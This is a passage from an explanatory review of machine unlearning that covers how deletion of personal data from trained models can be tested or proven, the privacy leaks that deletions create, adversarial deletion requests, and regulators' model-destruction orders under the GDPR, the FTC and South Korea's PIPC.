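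Providers can try to remove the marks. A standard defence reduced the rate of planted answers from 95.7% to 75.9%, but 30 test pictures were still more than enough for the test. A provider that recognises the test pictures can also falsify its answers, so the scheme assumes that users can send queries anonymously.

The test can't help anyone who didn't plant a mark before training. That includes a patient whose hospital wrote the records, a person described on other people's websites, and nearly everyone whose data has already been scraped. Adding a mark to the original web page now would not change a model that has finished training.

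A mark is also a much stronger signal than most personal data, because it links a distinctive pattern to a wrong answer across many examples. An approximate method could remove that link, producing a clean test result, but leave fainter traces of the unmarked pictures. Sommer and colleagues suggest using marks to evaluate approximate methods, but a clean result would be weaker evidence of removal for these methods than for retraining.

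### Why large language models are harder to test

Membership tests are weakest for the models that attract most legal attention. In the *Hubble* experiments, a simple test could barely detect a biography that appeared once in training. The 2025 study led by Hayes used stronger tests, with comparison models of up to 1 billion weights. Under realistic conditions, these tests ranked a training text above an unseen one less than 70% of the time.

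If a test could not detect a record before deletion, its failure to detect the record afterwards is not evidence of removal. A provider that reports finding no trace of a record should therefore also report the same test's result on the original model. For a biography that appeared once in the training data, both results would probably be close to chance.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, also found that tests often flag examples that were never in the training data but closely resemble ones that were. They imagine an investigator presenting a positive test in court and a company responding with evidence of how often the test flags similar examples that were not in the training data. Suppose a provider has removed the newspaper article about Anna Berg's treatment but kept a blog that paraphrases it. The test might still flag the article, and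 the provider would wrongly appear to have ignored the deletion request.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue more generally that to accuse a developer convincingly, a data owner must show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the developer had not used the data. That requires knowing how the same model would behave without the data. Outsiders can't establish this false positive rate because they don't know the rest of the training set, and nobody can afford to retrain a large commercial model many times.

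Researchers have tried to estimate a test's false positive rate from text the model can't have seen, such as articles written after its training ended. But newer articles differ from older ones in many ways. A test that compares Wikipedia pages from before 2017 with pages from 2023 may just be detecting mentions of recent events. Researchers can select newer texts that more closely resemble the older ones, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the resulting test detects little and applies to few cases.

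Even a perfectly matched set can't establish the false positive rate for a particular text, because it shows how one model performs on many texts, whereas the data owner needs to know how a range of models trained without that text would perform on it. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain article would still have a low loss on it, but none would on the comparison texts. The comparison would suggest a false positive rate of zero, when the real rate for that article is 50%.

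A newspaper could instead compare a model's results on a published article with its results on unpublished drafts of that article, which should be very similar. Zhang and colleagues object that other sites quote and discuss the published version, so a model may predict it better than the drafts without having trained on the article itself.

The argument is convincing when an outsider has only a finished commercial model. It is weaker when a regulator can order the provider to train comparison models, or when the deleted data came only from fine-tuning, as in the PaLM 2 experiment. In those cases somebody can observe how a model trained without the data behaves, though this costs money.

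Zhang and colleagues think data owners can still produce sound evidence in other ways, such as by adding a random mark to their data. Before publishing an article, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to it. Later, the newspaper could measure the model's loss on every possible nine-digit number and see where its own ranks. If the model never saw the article or a copy of it, the chosen number is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it has one of the k lowest losses among N numbers is then at most k/N, which is one in a million for the top 1,000 out of a billion. This test doesn't require retraining the model, because the newspaper made the random choice itself.

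The newspaper could repeat the test after a deletion request. If its number ranked near the top before and somewhere in the middle afterwards, the provider has probably removed the trace. But the test requires access to the model's probabilities, which a chat product may not show. A number that appears only once might also leave almost no trace in a large model. If the newspaper repeats the number across many pages, it has to list all of them in its request, and copies on other websites could keep the number in the model.

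Someone who did not plant test examples in the training data can still try to extract the deleted text from the model. Zhang and colleagues accept a long verbatim passage as evidence that a model was trained on it, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. After a deletion request, such a passage would show that the model still contains the text, though the provider might have removed the listed document and missed a copy. Failure to extract the text is weaker evidence that it is gone, since another prompt might succeed.

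## Proof that the provider carried out the deletion

Most of the tests described so far examine a model's answers, which the provider controls. The provider may also have reasons to mislead a verifier, since unlearning takes computation and can make the model less accurate. Lin and colleagues point out that a verifier can check an ordinary database deletion with certainty by searching for the record, whereas evidence about a model is only statistical.

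Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, found that image classifiers with unchanged internal representations passed tests based only on outputs in about 97% of trials. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence of deletion unless the verifier already trusts the provider to answer queries honestly. Without that trust, the verifier needs access to something besides the outputs.

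### Looking inside the model

When an image classifier processes a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a representation, and the final layer turns the last list into a label. Zhou and colleagues built a verifier that compares the representations in the original and updated models. It has to run both models on the forget set and on part of the retain set, but it doesn't need the weights or training logs.

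The verifier takes four measurements of each deleted photograph. It checks whether the same units still respond most strongly to the photograph, and how far the direction of the whole list of numbers has turned. It then uses each model to find the ten most similar photographs in a reference set, and compares the two groups. If six photographs appear in both groups, there are 14 different photographs in total, and the score is 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57. Finally, it measures how closely the deleted photograph resembles its nearest match with the same label, ranks that similarity against the reference photographs, and records how far the rank has fallen.

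Any further training shifts a model's representations, so a shift alone doesn't show that the model has forgotten anything. The verifier therefore takes the same measurements on an equal number of retained photographs and compares the two groups. It shuffles the photographs between the groups 1,000 times to find out how large a difference chance could produce. The model passes only if the second-largest of its four differences is bigger than in about 95% of the shuffles, so one unusual measurement isn't enough. In tests on individual photographs, leaving out the comparison with retained ones lowered the verifier's accuracy from 95.7% to 77.4%.

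Zhou and colleagues tested the verifier on three datasets and six unlearning methods, including full retraining. It accepted 98.9% of the models that had really unlearned a whole class of photographs and 94.9% of those that had unlearned individual photographs. It rejected more than 99% of the models designed to fool output tests. It was wrong a little more often when the team used ordinary training to train a model further on the photographs it was supposed to forget. The verifier still accepted the model in about 7% of those audits for individual photographs.

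These figures are for very large requests. Each request for individual photographs covered a tenth of the training data, or 5,000 pictures in one of the datasets. Accuracy fell to 80.6% when the request covered 1% of the data, and one person's request would usually be far smaller. Retraining without a single typical photograph probably changes the model's representation of it very little, which leaves the verifier almost nothing to measure.

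The verifier also often accepts incomplete deletions. When the provider had removed only three quarters of the requested photographs, the verifier accepted the model 65% of the time, or 84% when the request covered a whole class. A provider that skipped a quarter of the people in a batch of requests would therefore pass more often than not.

A provider might also try to falsify the internal signals. Zhou and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the provider doesn't know which retained photographs the verifier will use. The surest way would be to unlearn the data properly and then imitate the result, which takes more work than complying. That should deter a provider that wants to save computation, but it is less likely to deter one that wants to keep the accuracy it gained from the data. Zhou and colleagues did not test such attacks, and all their models were image classifiers.

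The most important assumption is that the model the provider submits for the audit is the one the public uses. The verifier must also trust that the "original" model is the one that was in service before the request, and that the equipment reports the internal signals accurately.

### Replaying the training run

A provider that says it has retrained its model can give the verifier its data, code, training log and checkpoints. The verifier then repeats some or all of the training steps and compares the resulting weights with the checkpoints. Repeating every step takes about as much computation as the retraining did, so a verifier might prefer to check a random sample of steps.

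Checking random training steps is a poor way to find one person's record. Suppose a provider trains on a million examples in batches of 100 and makes five passes through the data. The run has 50,000 steps, and each example appears in only five of them. If the provider falsifies the log entries for those five steps to hide that it used the record, a verifier who reruns 300 random steps has about a 3% chance of checking any of them.

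In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) consider sending users the data, the random seeds and the trained weights so they can repeat the training themselves. They reject this as proof because different datasets can lead to nearly the same weights (the forging argument). Sending all this would also give every user everyone else's data.

*zkUnlearner* makes forging harder by preventing the provider from choosing its training batches. Training takes its random numbers from a verifiable random function, so the provider can't influence them and others can check them. With 256 examples, one of them deleted, a forger who can choose freely has about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ possible batches of ten. Verifiable random numbers reduce that to 26 in each pass.

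This doesn't help if the data contain a near-duplicate of the deleted record, because the duplicate has almost the same effect in any batch. *zkUnlearner* adds a check that flags examples with gradients very close to the deleted record's. It leaves open what the provider should do with a flagged example, since it may belong to someone who wants it kept.

A provider could also make its logs more credible by publishing a hash of them during the original training. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same code. The provider would publish the hash before it knew who would ask for deletion. If it later edited that person out of the log, the log would no longer match the hash.

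### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter. The processor signs a statement identifying the code and data in the enclave, and the manufacturer confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip. A verifier can then check which program ran on which data without seeing the data.

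*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) uses SGX, Intel's secure enclave technology, to check deletions from models trained on separate shards of the data. The data owner keeps a hash of the data they hand over. Before any deletion, the enclave attests that the deployed models were trained on that data. After a deletion request, it retrains the affected models without the deleted record and attests to the new ones. The enclave checks the intermediate models itself, so the owner only has to check the final one.

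A widely used version of SGX left programs only about 94 megabytes of protected memory, enough for 23 million weights at four bytes each. Weng and colleagues therefore keep most of the data and models in ordinary memory, and the enclave checks that nobody has altered them. Nvidia has since added a protected mode to its data-centre graphics processors, starting with the H100, which makes the approach more plausible for language models.

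The verifier must still trust the manufacturer and the chip. Researchers have stolen secret keys from enclaves through side channels, such as patterns in how a program uses memory. Someone with the right key could sign false statements. Weng and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks from their analysis, along with attacks that divert the program from its intended sequence of steps. This exclusion matters more here than in ordinary cloud computing because the party under suspicion owns the machine and can experiment on it indefinitely.

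*zkUnlearner* argues that secure hardware doesn't stop forging, since the enclave will train on whatever batches the provider selects. This seems fixable by having the attested program draw the batches itself inside the enclave, so that the provider can't select them.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The provider performs a calculation and produces a file showing that it followed the agreed steps. Anyone can check the file, and producing a valid one without following the steps is believed to be computationally infeasible. A "zero-knowledge" proof also reveals nothing about the data or the weights.

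In Eisenhofer and colleagues' system, the provider keeps one list of the records in its training data and another of the records it has deleted. Each record includes an identifier, so two people with the same data have different records. The provider publishes a hash of each list, of the model, and of any other information the training program needs to continue. These four hashes commit the provider to what it hashed without disclosing it. But a hash hides a record only if others can't guess the record. If a record contained only someone's age, anyone could hash every possible age and compare the results.

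Suppose the training list contains 40, 42, 44 and 114, and the fourth person asks for deletion. The provider moves 114 to the deleted list, updates the model and publishes four new hashes. It then proves that it obtained the new model by applying the agreed unlearning procedure to the old one, that no record is on both lists, and that every record already on the deleted list is still there. The fourth person receives a separate short proof that their record is on the deleted list, which takes less than a second to check. Because no record can be on both lists, their record isn't in the training data.

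The provider could still put the 114 deleted examples back into the training data next month. Every later update therefore needs a new proof that the two lists don't overlap, which somebody has to check. A person who left the service years ago would have to keep checking for as long as the provider kept updating the model. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a trusted auditor could check the proofs for everyone.

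The proof shows that the provider ran the agreed procedure, but not that the procedure works. One of the three procedures tested subtracts the logged updates for the deleted record, which gave a badly wrong answer in the one-number model. A provider using that procedure could produce a valid proof even though the deletion was bad, so the verifier has to judge the procedure before relying on the proof.

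*zkUnlearner* uses a single, fixed list of records. Each record has a hidden switch, 1 or 0, which multiplies its contribution to training. With the switches at 1, 1, 1 and 0, the four contributions add up to 126, and dividing by 3, the number of switches still on, gives 42. The provider can't quietly add new records, and outsiders can't see how many people have asked for deletion. In a sharded system, the provider needs to prove only that it retrained the affected shards.

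### How large a model the proofs can handle

*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual roles. A company sends a model to its customers' phones, where each copy adapts to its user's private data. If the company later has to remove some training data, it wants each phone to prove that the copy was updated, without revealing that copy. The company sends a list of the weights that matter most to the forget set. The phone sets those weights to zero and adjusts the others by a fixed formula to preserve the model's performance for the user.

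The table shows how long such proofs take. The times come from different computers and proof systems, so they give a sense of scale but can't be used to rank the systems.

| Source | Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Linear regression, 100 examples | Retraining without 10 examples | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | The same | Subtracting logged updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
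| Eisenhofer and colleagues | The same | Gradient ascent on the 10 examples | 53 s | 20 s |
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Network with 4 hidden units | Training on 100 examples | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |
| *zkUnlearner* | Network with 4 hidden units | One training step on 50 examples | 0.94 s | 0.2 s |
| Maheri and colleagues | Image model, about 86 million weights | Zeroing and adjusting weights | about 2 hours | 10 min |

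The networks with four hidden units have only a few dozen weights. In *zkUnlearner*, proving time grows in proportion to the number of training steps, so 1,000 steps would take about 16 minutes. The proof is 192 bytes however long the training is. The proof system behind these figures needs a one-time setup involving secret values. Anyone who kept those values could forge proofs, so the provider can't run the setup alone. Eisenhofer and colleagues chose a system that avoids this problem.

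The image model is more than a million times larger than those networks, but its proof only shows that the new weights satisfy the formula's equations, much as one can check a square root by squaring it. The proof doesn't cover any training. Maheri and colleagues estimate that proving a full retraining of the same model would take 25 million hours, or about 2,850 years, on a computer with 32 processor cores. Even divided perfectly among 10,000 such computers, the work would take more than three months. The 7-billion-weight FlexOlmo model is about 80 times larger than the image model.

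Proofs are therefore practical for larger models only when the unlearning procedure is simple, and simple procedures tend to give weaker assurance that the data are gone. Even in the linear regression tests, the fastest procedure to prove was gradient ascent, which doesn't guarantee forgetting.

After unlearning, the image model's accuracy on the kind of data it was supposed to forget fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, compared with 50.1% after retraining. Similar accuracy is weak evidence of forgetting, and the membership test added little. It scored 0.54 before unlearning and 0.502 afterwards, where 0.5 is guessing, so it could barely detect the data to begin with. Maheri and colleagues state that their proof guarantees that the procedure was carried out, not that the model forgot the data. They also tested the procedure on a language model with 125 million weights, where accuracy on the forgotten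 material was again close to that of a retrained model.

For small models, a provider could combine a proof that it ran an unlearning procedure with a mathematical guarantee for that procedure. The Newton step for linear models looks like a good candidate. The proof could skip repeating the Hessian inversion and show only that multiplying the Hessian by the change in the weights gives the deleted example's gradient. It would also have to show that the provider honestly drew the random numbers that hide the remaining error, and verifiable random functions could help with that.

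Researchers are now working on proofs for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is about zero-knowledge proofs of training, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) is about auditing deletion.

### The audited model and the deployed model

A provider could carry out a deletion correctly on one model but keep using another to answer the public, which Weng and colleagues call forking. Their enclave can attest that a test prediction came from the new model, and they suggest that another auditor, also running in an enclave, monitor later predictions. Maheri and colleagues require every later answer to come from the model whose hash the verifier accepted. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat forking as a separate problem, for which other researchers have developed proofs that a given model produced a given answer.

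Proving that every answer came from the new model would be far too slow. Maheri and colleagues report that their two-hour proof of unlearning takes less computation than a typical proof of a single answer. An auditor could instead collect answers as an ordinary customer and demand proofs for a random sample. If 1% of answers came from the old model, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would be much less likely to catch a provider that used the old model only for a few rare kinds of question.

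*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) treats the proof of unlearning as one of a series of linked proofs covering a whole AI system. These proofs could connect the training data to the model and the model to its answers, but each one would add to the proving time.

### False starting records and hidden copies

All these methods need a trustworthy starting point. Eisenhofer and colleagues start with an empty training list and prove every later addition, so the final model can't depend on records outside the list. Nearly every model in service today was trained without such proofs. Its provider can publish a hash of the weights now, but nobody can tell from the hash which data the model was trained on. Maheri and colleagues assume that the first hash is valid.

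A complete history doesn't solve the problem of copies either. The provider could delete the fourth person's value, 114, and add it again under an invented person's identifier. The two records would have different hashes, so the proof that the lists don't overlap would still succeed. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a public log of additions could expose such cases, but acknowledge that an honest newcomer might have the same value. With scraped data, a copy could remain without any cheating by the provider, because another website's copy of a deleted article counts as a separate record.

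None of the methods can show that the provider has destroyed the old model or every copy of the data, because a proof about one computer can't show what is stored on another. Maheri and colleagues exclude this destruction from their guarantee, and Eisenhofer and colleagues call secure erasure a separate, difficult problem. A provider that secretly kept the old model could use its answers to fine-tune the next one, which might restore some of the influence the provider had proved it removed.

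## What a deletion can reveal or damage

A deletion may expose the person who asked for it, even if the provider can prove it carried out the deletion correctly. When the fourth person's record leaves the one-number model, the mean changes from 60 to 42. Anyone who has seen both means, and knows that the first covered four people, can calculate the deleted value as 4 × 60 − 3 × 42 = 114. One mean alone is not enough to do this. Less accurate unlearning would have protected the person slightly better, since an updated mean of 43 would have given the wrong value, 111.

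Meeting the usual definitions of unlearning doesn't prevent this leak, because the updated model here is identical to a retrained one. The leak comes from comparing the updated model with the one it replaced.

### Comparing two versions

In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020), Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed that comparing a classifier before and after a deletion can identify the people whose data was removed. Their attacker queries both versions with the same record and uses comparison models to judge whether the change in label probabilities is typical of a deletion. With one decision tree, an ordinary membership test on the original model scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, while the attack using both versions scored 0.89, so the deletion exposed people who had been almost undetectable.

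Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, recovered the deleted record itself, even after full retraining. Suppose a provider fits a straight line to the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 7), which gives y = 2.2x − 0.8. Someone deletes the last point, and retraining gives y = x. The old intercept minus the new one is −0.8, and the old slope minus the new one is 1.2. An attacker who knows that x averaged 1.5 and x² averaged 3.5 in the original data can calculate

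1 × (−0.8) + 1.5 × 1.2 = 1

1.5 × (−0.8) + 3.5 × 1.2 = 3

The second result divided by the first is 3, the deleted person's x. If the attacker also knows that there were four points, the 7 follows too. With more variables, the same calculation is

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = αx

where β⁺ and β⁻ are the weights before and after the deletion, x is the deleted record, α is a single number, and C is a matrix that describes how the variables vary together.

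The attacker needs the model's exact weights from before and after the deletion of only one record. The attacker doesn't need the training data, because similar public data give a good estimate of C. Recovery was nearly perfect for linear regression, and the pictures recovered from simple image classifiers closely resembled the deleted ones.

The attack also works on a linear layer on top of a fixed public network, the kind of model best suited to certified removal. The random numbers that Guo and colleagues add before training don't help, at least for least squares, because they are the same in both versions of the model and cancel out in the difference.

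### The same leak in language models

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, found a similar leak in language models with up to 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned a model on a dataset, then started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on 90% of the same data. The attacker knows the beginning of a deleted passage and tries to continue it, choosing each word by exaggerating the difference between the versions:

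score = p(new) × (p(old) / p(new))^w

Here p(old) and p(new) are the probabilities that the two versions give to the word, and w was 1.4 or 2. Suppose the old version gives "asthma" 30% and "diabetes" 20%, while the new one gives them 30% and 5%. Under the old version alone, "asthma" is more likely. With w = 2, "asthma" scores 0.3 and "diabetes" scores 0.8, so the attacker chooses "diabetes". The attacker also ignores any word that had a very low probability under the old version.

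The table gives the share of deleted passages that the attacker completed exactly.

| Deleted text | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors, Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Simulated patient records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

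The retraining worked, since almost nothing leaked from the new version alone. Much of the leak comes from the old version, which anyone with a saved copy could have queried anyway. The deletion itself added 7 percentage points to the leak for the patient records. Wu and colleagues removed a tenth of a fine-tuning dataset at once, so it is unclear how much comparing the two versions would reveal about one web page in a large model's pretraining data.

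### Batches, noise and old versions

A provider can make comparisons less informative by processing several deletion requests together. If the people with 44 and 114 leave at the same time, the mean of the other two is 41, and the attacker learns only that the deleted values add up to 4 × 60 − 2 × 41 = 158. Someone who already knows the 44 can still work out the 114. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the attacker's score fell from 0.97 to 0.84 when the provider deleted 0.2% of the training data in one batch. Training in shards also lowered the score, because each record has less effect on the combined answer.

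Noise can protect a simple statistic with little loss of accuracy. If the provider adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each published mean, the attacker's result is typically off by 10, because the calculation multiplies one error by four and the other by three. With a thousand people, the same noise would typically make the result off by more than 2,800. For a logistic regression model, differentially private training reduced the attacker's score to about 0.5. Language models are harder to protect this way. When Wu and colleagues added enough noise to remove most of the attacker's advantage from having both versions, the model was barely better on the retained text than before fine-tuning. Adding unrelated training data, even ten times as much as they had deleted, helped only slightly.

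A classifier can also give out less information. Showing only the predicted label almost completely stopped the attack by Chen and colleagues, although showing only the highest probability did not. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues warn in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) that attacks using only labels can still succeed with more queries, and that an attacker can get around query limits by opening many accounts.

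Withdrawing the old version is sensible, but it doesn't erase saved answers, and a provider can't recall downloaded weights. *Forget Unlearning* adds that partial computations kept to speed up later deletions can leak deleted data over a series of releases. The old version may still be needed as evidence, since the verifier of Zhou and colleagues has to examine both the old and new models, but a provider could give an auditor private access to it.

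The provider of an open-weight model could invite deletion requests during a preview and publish the weights only after processing them. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) point out in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* that someone who sees no problem in the preview may find that the final model recites their data, when it is too late to request deletion.

### People who made no request

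A deletion can reveal information about people whose data remains. Suppose a provider publishes a median, taking the lower of the two middle values when the count is even. For 40, 42 and 44, the median is 42. If the person whose value is 44 leaves, the median becomes 40, which is the value of someone who did not request a deletion.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the median as an example, then proves a stronger result for an artificial task. A provider can perform this task once with strong differential privacy, but if it retrains perfectly after every deletion, an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset. Because the task is artificial, the result is a warning about defining unlearning as perfect retraining more than about ordinary models.

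Under one proposed standard, someone who makes deletion requests should learn nothing about the remaining people beyond what the first model and the deleted values already reveal. Releasing the updated mean meets this standard, because anyone who knows the original mean of 60, the count of four and the deleted value of 114 can already calculate the new mean of 42. The standard doesn't protect the person whose data was deleted, because anyone who knows the count and both means can calculate the 114.

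Removing the most exposed training examples can make others easier to identify. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used 200,000 image classifiers to measure how easily a membership test could identify each of 50,000 small photographs as training data. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed photographs and trained new models on the rest. At a threshold that wrongly flagged one unused photograph in 10,000, the test identified 0.1% of the remaining 45,000 photographs before the removal and 0.6% after it.

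Removing 5,000 random photographs did not have this effect. A few similar but even more unusual photographs seem to hide an unusual one. Removing ten carefully chosen photographs raised the test's accuracy on another from 66% to 81%. Replacing the removed photographs with unrelated unusual ones did not restore the protection.

A reassuring test result can therefore become outdated when other people's data is deleted, particularly if those people were the most exposed. However, this experiment removed a tenth of the data, far more than a provider would normally expect. When Chen and colleagues deleted a single record and used both versions of the model to look for the remaining records, the attacker scored below 0.6. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also found that access to both versions helps an attacker identify retained records.

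Approximate unlearning can have the same side effect. Brännvall and colleagues point out that two of the methods tested by Hayes and colleagues increased leakage for more than half of the remaining records. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) found that all three methods it tested raised the risk for some retained records, in some cases beyond the limit guaranteed by private training. *GraphToxin* (2025) reports that in models of networks, traces of a deleted member remain in the model's behaviour towards that member's direct neighbours, even after retraining.

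Unlearning may also suppress information that nobody asked to delete. *PrivUn* (2026) tested unlearning on personal details in Enron emails. Unlearning just 5% of the data made both those details and associated ones almost unrecoverable under one kind of attack, but another kind could still recover much of both.

Brännvall and colleagues suggest protecting people during training instead, by giving the most exposed records less weight and adding noise. On one benchmark, this clearly reduced the risk without a significant loss of accuracy. The risk did not visibly move to other records, though the researchers did not examine this in detail.

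### Accuracy for small groups

Deletions can make a model less accurate for people similar to those whose data was deleted. Cianfarani and Cohen analyse a simple model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly for any group with at least one example in the data, and guesses for every other group. Suppose a group makes up three people in a thousand. Deleting two of their examples doesn't affect the model's accuracy, but if all three are deleted, the model is wrong half the time about people in that group, while its overall accuracy falls by only 0.15 percentage points. A provider that monitors only overall accuracy would probably not notice.

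*Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) found that, in a model of German bank clients grouped by gender, deleting a given share of the disadvantaged group's records reduced accuracy and increased bias more than deleting the same share of the other group's.

For language models, the evidence is about privacy rather than accuracy. In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) used the Enron emails, where Houston's telephone area code appears 135,307 times and Allentown's appears once. They put the rare code into emails chosen for deletion, without changing the rest of the text. Across similar tests on three datasets, two language models and six unlearning methods, the rare versions usually leaked at least 20% more after unlearning. People from small groups may therefore get a less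 complete deletion, as well as a less accurate model when the data of others like them is deleted.

Repeated unlearning updates can also degrade a model for all its users. *AMUN* (2025) found that accuracy fell over a series of deletion requests when its method had no access to the retain set, and suggested letting requests accumulate before updating the model.

### Requests meant to cause damage

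Someone could make a model worse by choosing which training examples to delete. Cianfarani and Cohen trained an image classifier on 25,000 photographs and deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, retraining after each batch. Random deletions left the classifier 83.2% accurate. Deleting the photographs that seemed to contribute most to accuracy left it 81.6% accurate when they fixed the order in advance, but 62.7% accurate when they recalculated the order after every batch. SCRUB, an approximate method, was much less affected than retraining.

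An attacker would have to know the whole training set and control more than a third of it to do this. Even thousands of deletion requests would cover only a tiny share of a large language model's training data. For such a model, the bigger danger may be an unstable unlearning method such as gradient ascent.

Attackers can target more than a model's accuracy. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes requests that distort how certain a model appears without changing its predicted labels. This could matter in a clinic that sends uncertain cases to a doctor. Other attackers try to make unlearning slow and compute-intensive, for example by contributing records that quickly use up a certified method's error budget.

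*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) warns that malicious requests to a large system will arrive mixed with ordinary ones. A provider can still block some malicious requests by accepting only those that identify a record it already holds, and deleting that record instead of a copy the requester supplies. According to *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024), this defeats attacks that rely on altering the data at the time of the request. It doesn't stop the attack that paper proposes, which uses harmless-looking data the attacker contributed before training.

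The provider can also check that the record concerns the requester. The GDPR lets a controller ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about someone's identity, and refuse requests that it can prove are manifestly unfounded or excessive. These rules would help against someone trying to delete other people's records, but they would not justify refusing a request merely because the record is valuable to the model or because people coordinated. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of an authors' guild whose members vote to withdraw their novels together. A sudden cluster of requests is a reason to check identities and test the new model more carefully, but it isn't proof of bad faith.

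When a valid deletion request would damage the model, the provider can delete the stored records immediately and batch the model update with others, within the legal deadline. Before releasing the new version, the provider should measure accuracy separately for small groups and check that the model's confidence still matches how often it is right. If a group has lost accuracy, the provider could lawfully collect new data from similar people, a remedy Cianfarani and Cohen mention but did not test. Batching also prevents attackers from seeing the effect of each deletion before choosing the next, although someone with the whole training set could simulate those effects on their own copy of the model.

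## What regulators order and what auditors check

If a provider ignores a deletion request, or the person who made it doubts the provider's claim of removal, the usual next step is to complain to a regulator. In the EU, this is the national supervisory authority, which can act against the model as well as the training data.

### Powers under the GDPR

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB describes what an authority may do once it finds that a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully. It can issue a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it had no right to use. If erasing only that part is impossible, the authority can order erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both. It can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it.

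Every measure must be proportionate. The authority may consider the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data involved, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider what the provider could do to repair the breach, and the board gives retraining as an example. A provider that can retrain therefore has a good argument for keeping its product. The wording does not exclude other kinds of unlearning, though the provider would presumably have to show that they worked.

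Under these criteria, an authority is unlikely to order the deletion of a large language model over one person's record. A deletion order is much easier to justify when most of the training data was unlawful, and regulators outside Europe have used it mainly in such cases.

An order can also affect companies that only use the model. The developer may have to tell them about the erasure, and the board expects these companies to check whether a court or authority has found that the developer broke the law.

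### Orders to destroy a model

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces model deletion orders, also called algorithmic disgorgement, to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political data company that had collected Facebook users' information through an app. The FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy the information and any algorithms or equations derived from it.

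The FTC applied the remedy to facial recognition in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company switched on face recognition for most users without asking and kept photos from closed accounts that it had promised to delete. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photos and videos.

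Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) quote the order's definition, which covers models developed "in whole or in part" with the biometric information. The words "in part" make the order much broader than a requirement to unlearn. The definition would apparently cover a model trained on one user's face, even if the company had also used many lawful photographs. It also seems to cover a model after unlearning, because the model's starting weights came from the same data. Only a model trained again from a point before that data was used, for example by full retraining or replay, would clearly fall outside it.

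The order is this broad because the FTC wanted to take away what the company had gained. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* quotes Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Unlike an output filter, exact unlearning would remove that gain, at least in theory, because it would leave the company with a model it could have built lawfully.

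Later settlements extended the remedy. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a deletion order in December 2023. Mintz describes the case as the FTC's first use of its unfairness powers against an allegedly discriminatory use of AI. The order also required Rite Aid to ask third parties that had received the data to delete it.

South Korea's order of January 2025 is closer to a GDPR case because it came from a data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). According to PIPC (2025), the payment service Kakao Pay sent information about all its users to Alipay three times in 2018, without their consent. Alipay used it to build a model that scored how likely each customer was to have enough money for Apple App Store purchases. Kakao Pay then sent new data every day from June 2019 to May 2024, covering about 40 million people. Many of them used Android phones and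 had no need for such a score.

The commission fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and Apple 2.4 billion won, and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. It reasoned that Alipay had built the model on unlawfully transferred data, so destroying the model addressed the root of the violation. Proportionality was presumably not hard to show, since the model's whole purpose depended on that data. An analysis published by the IAPP contrasts this order with the approach of European authorities, which had so far focused on the underlying data.

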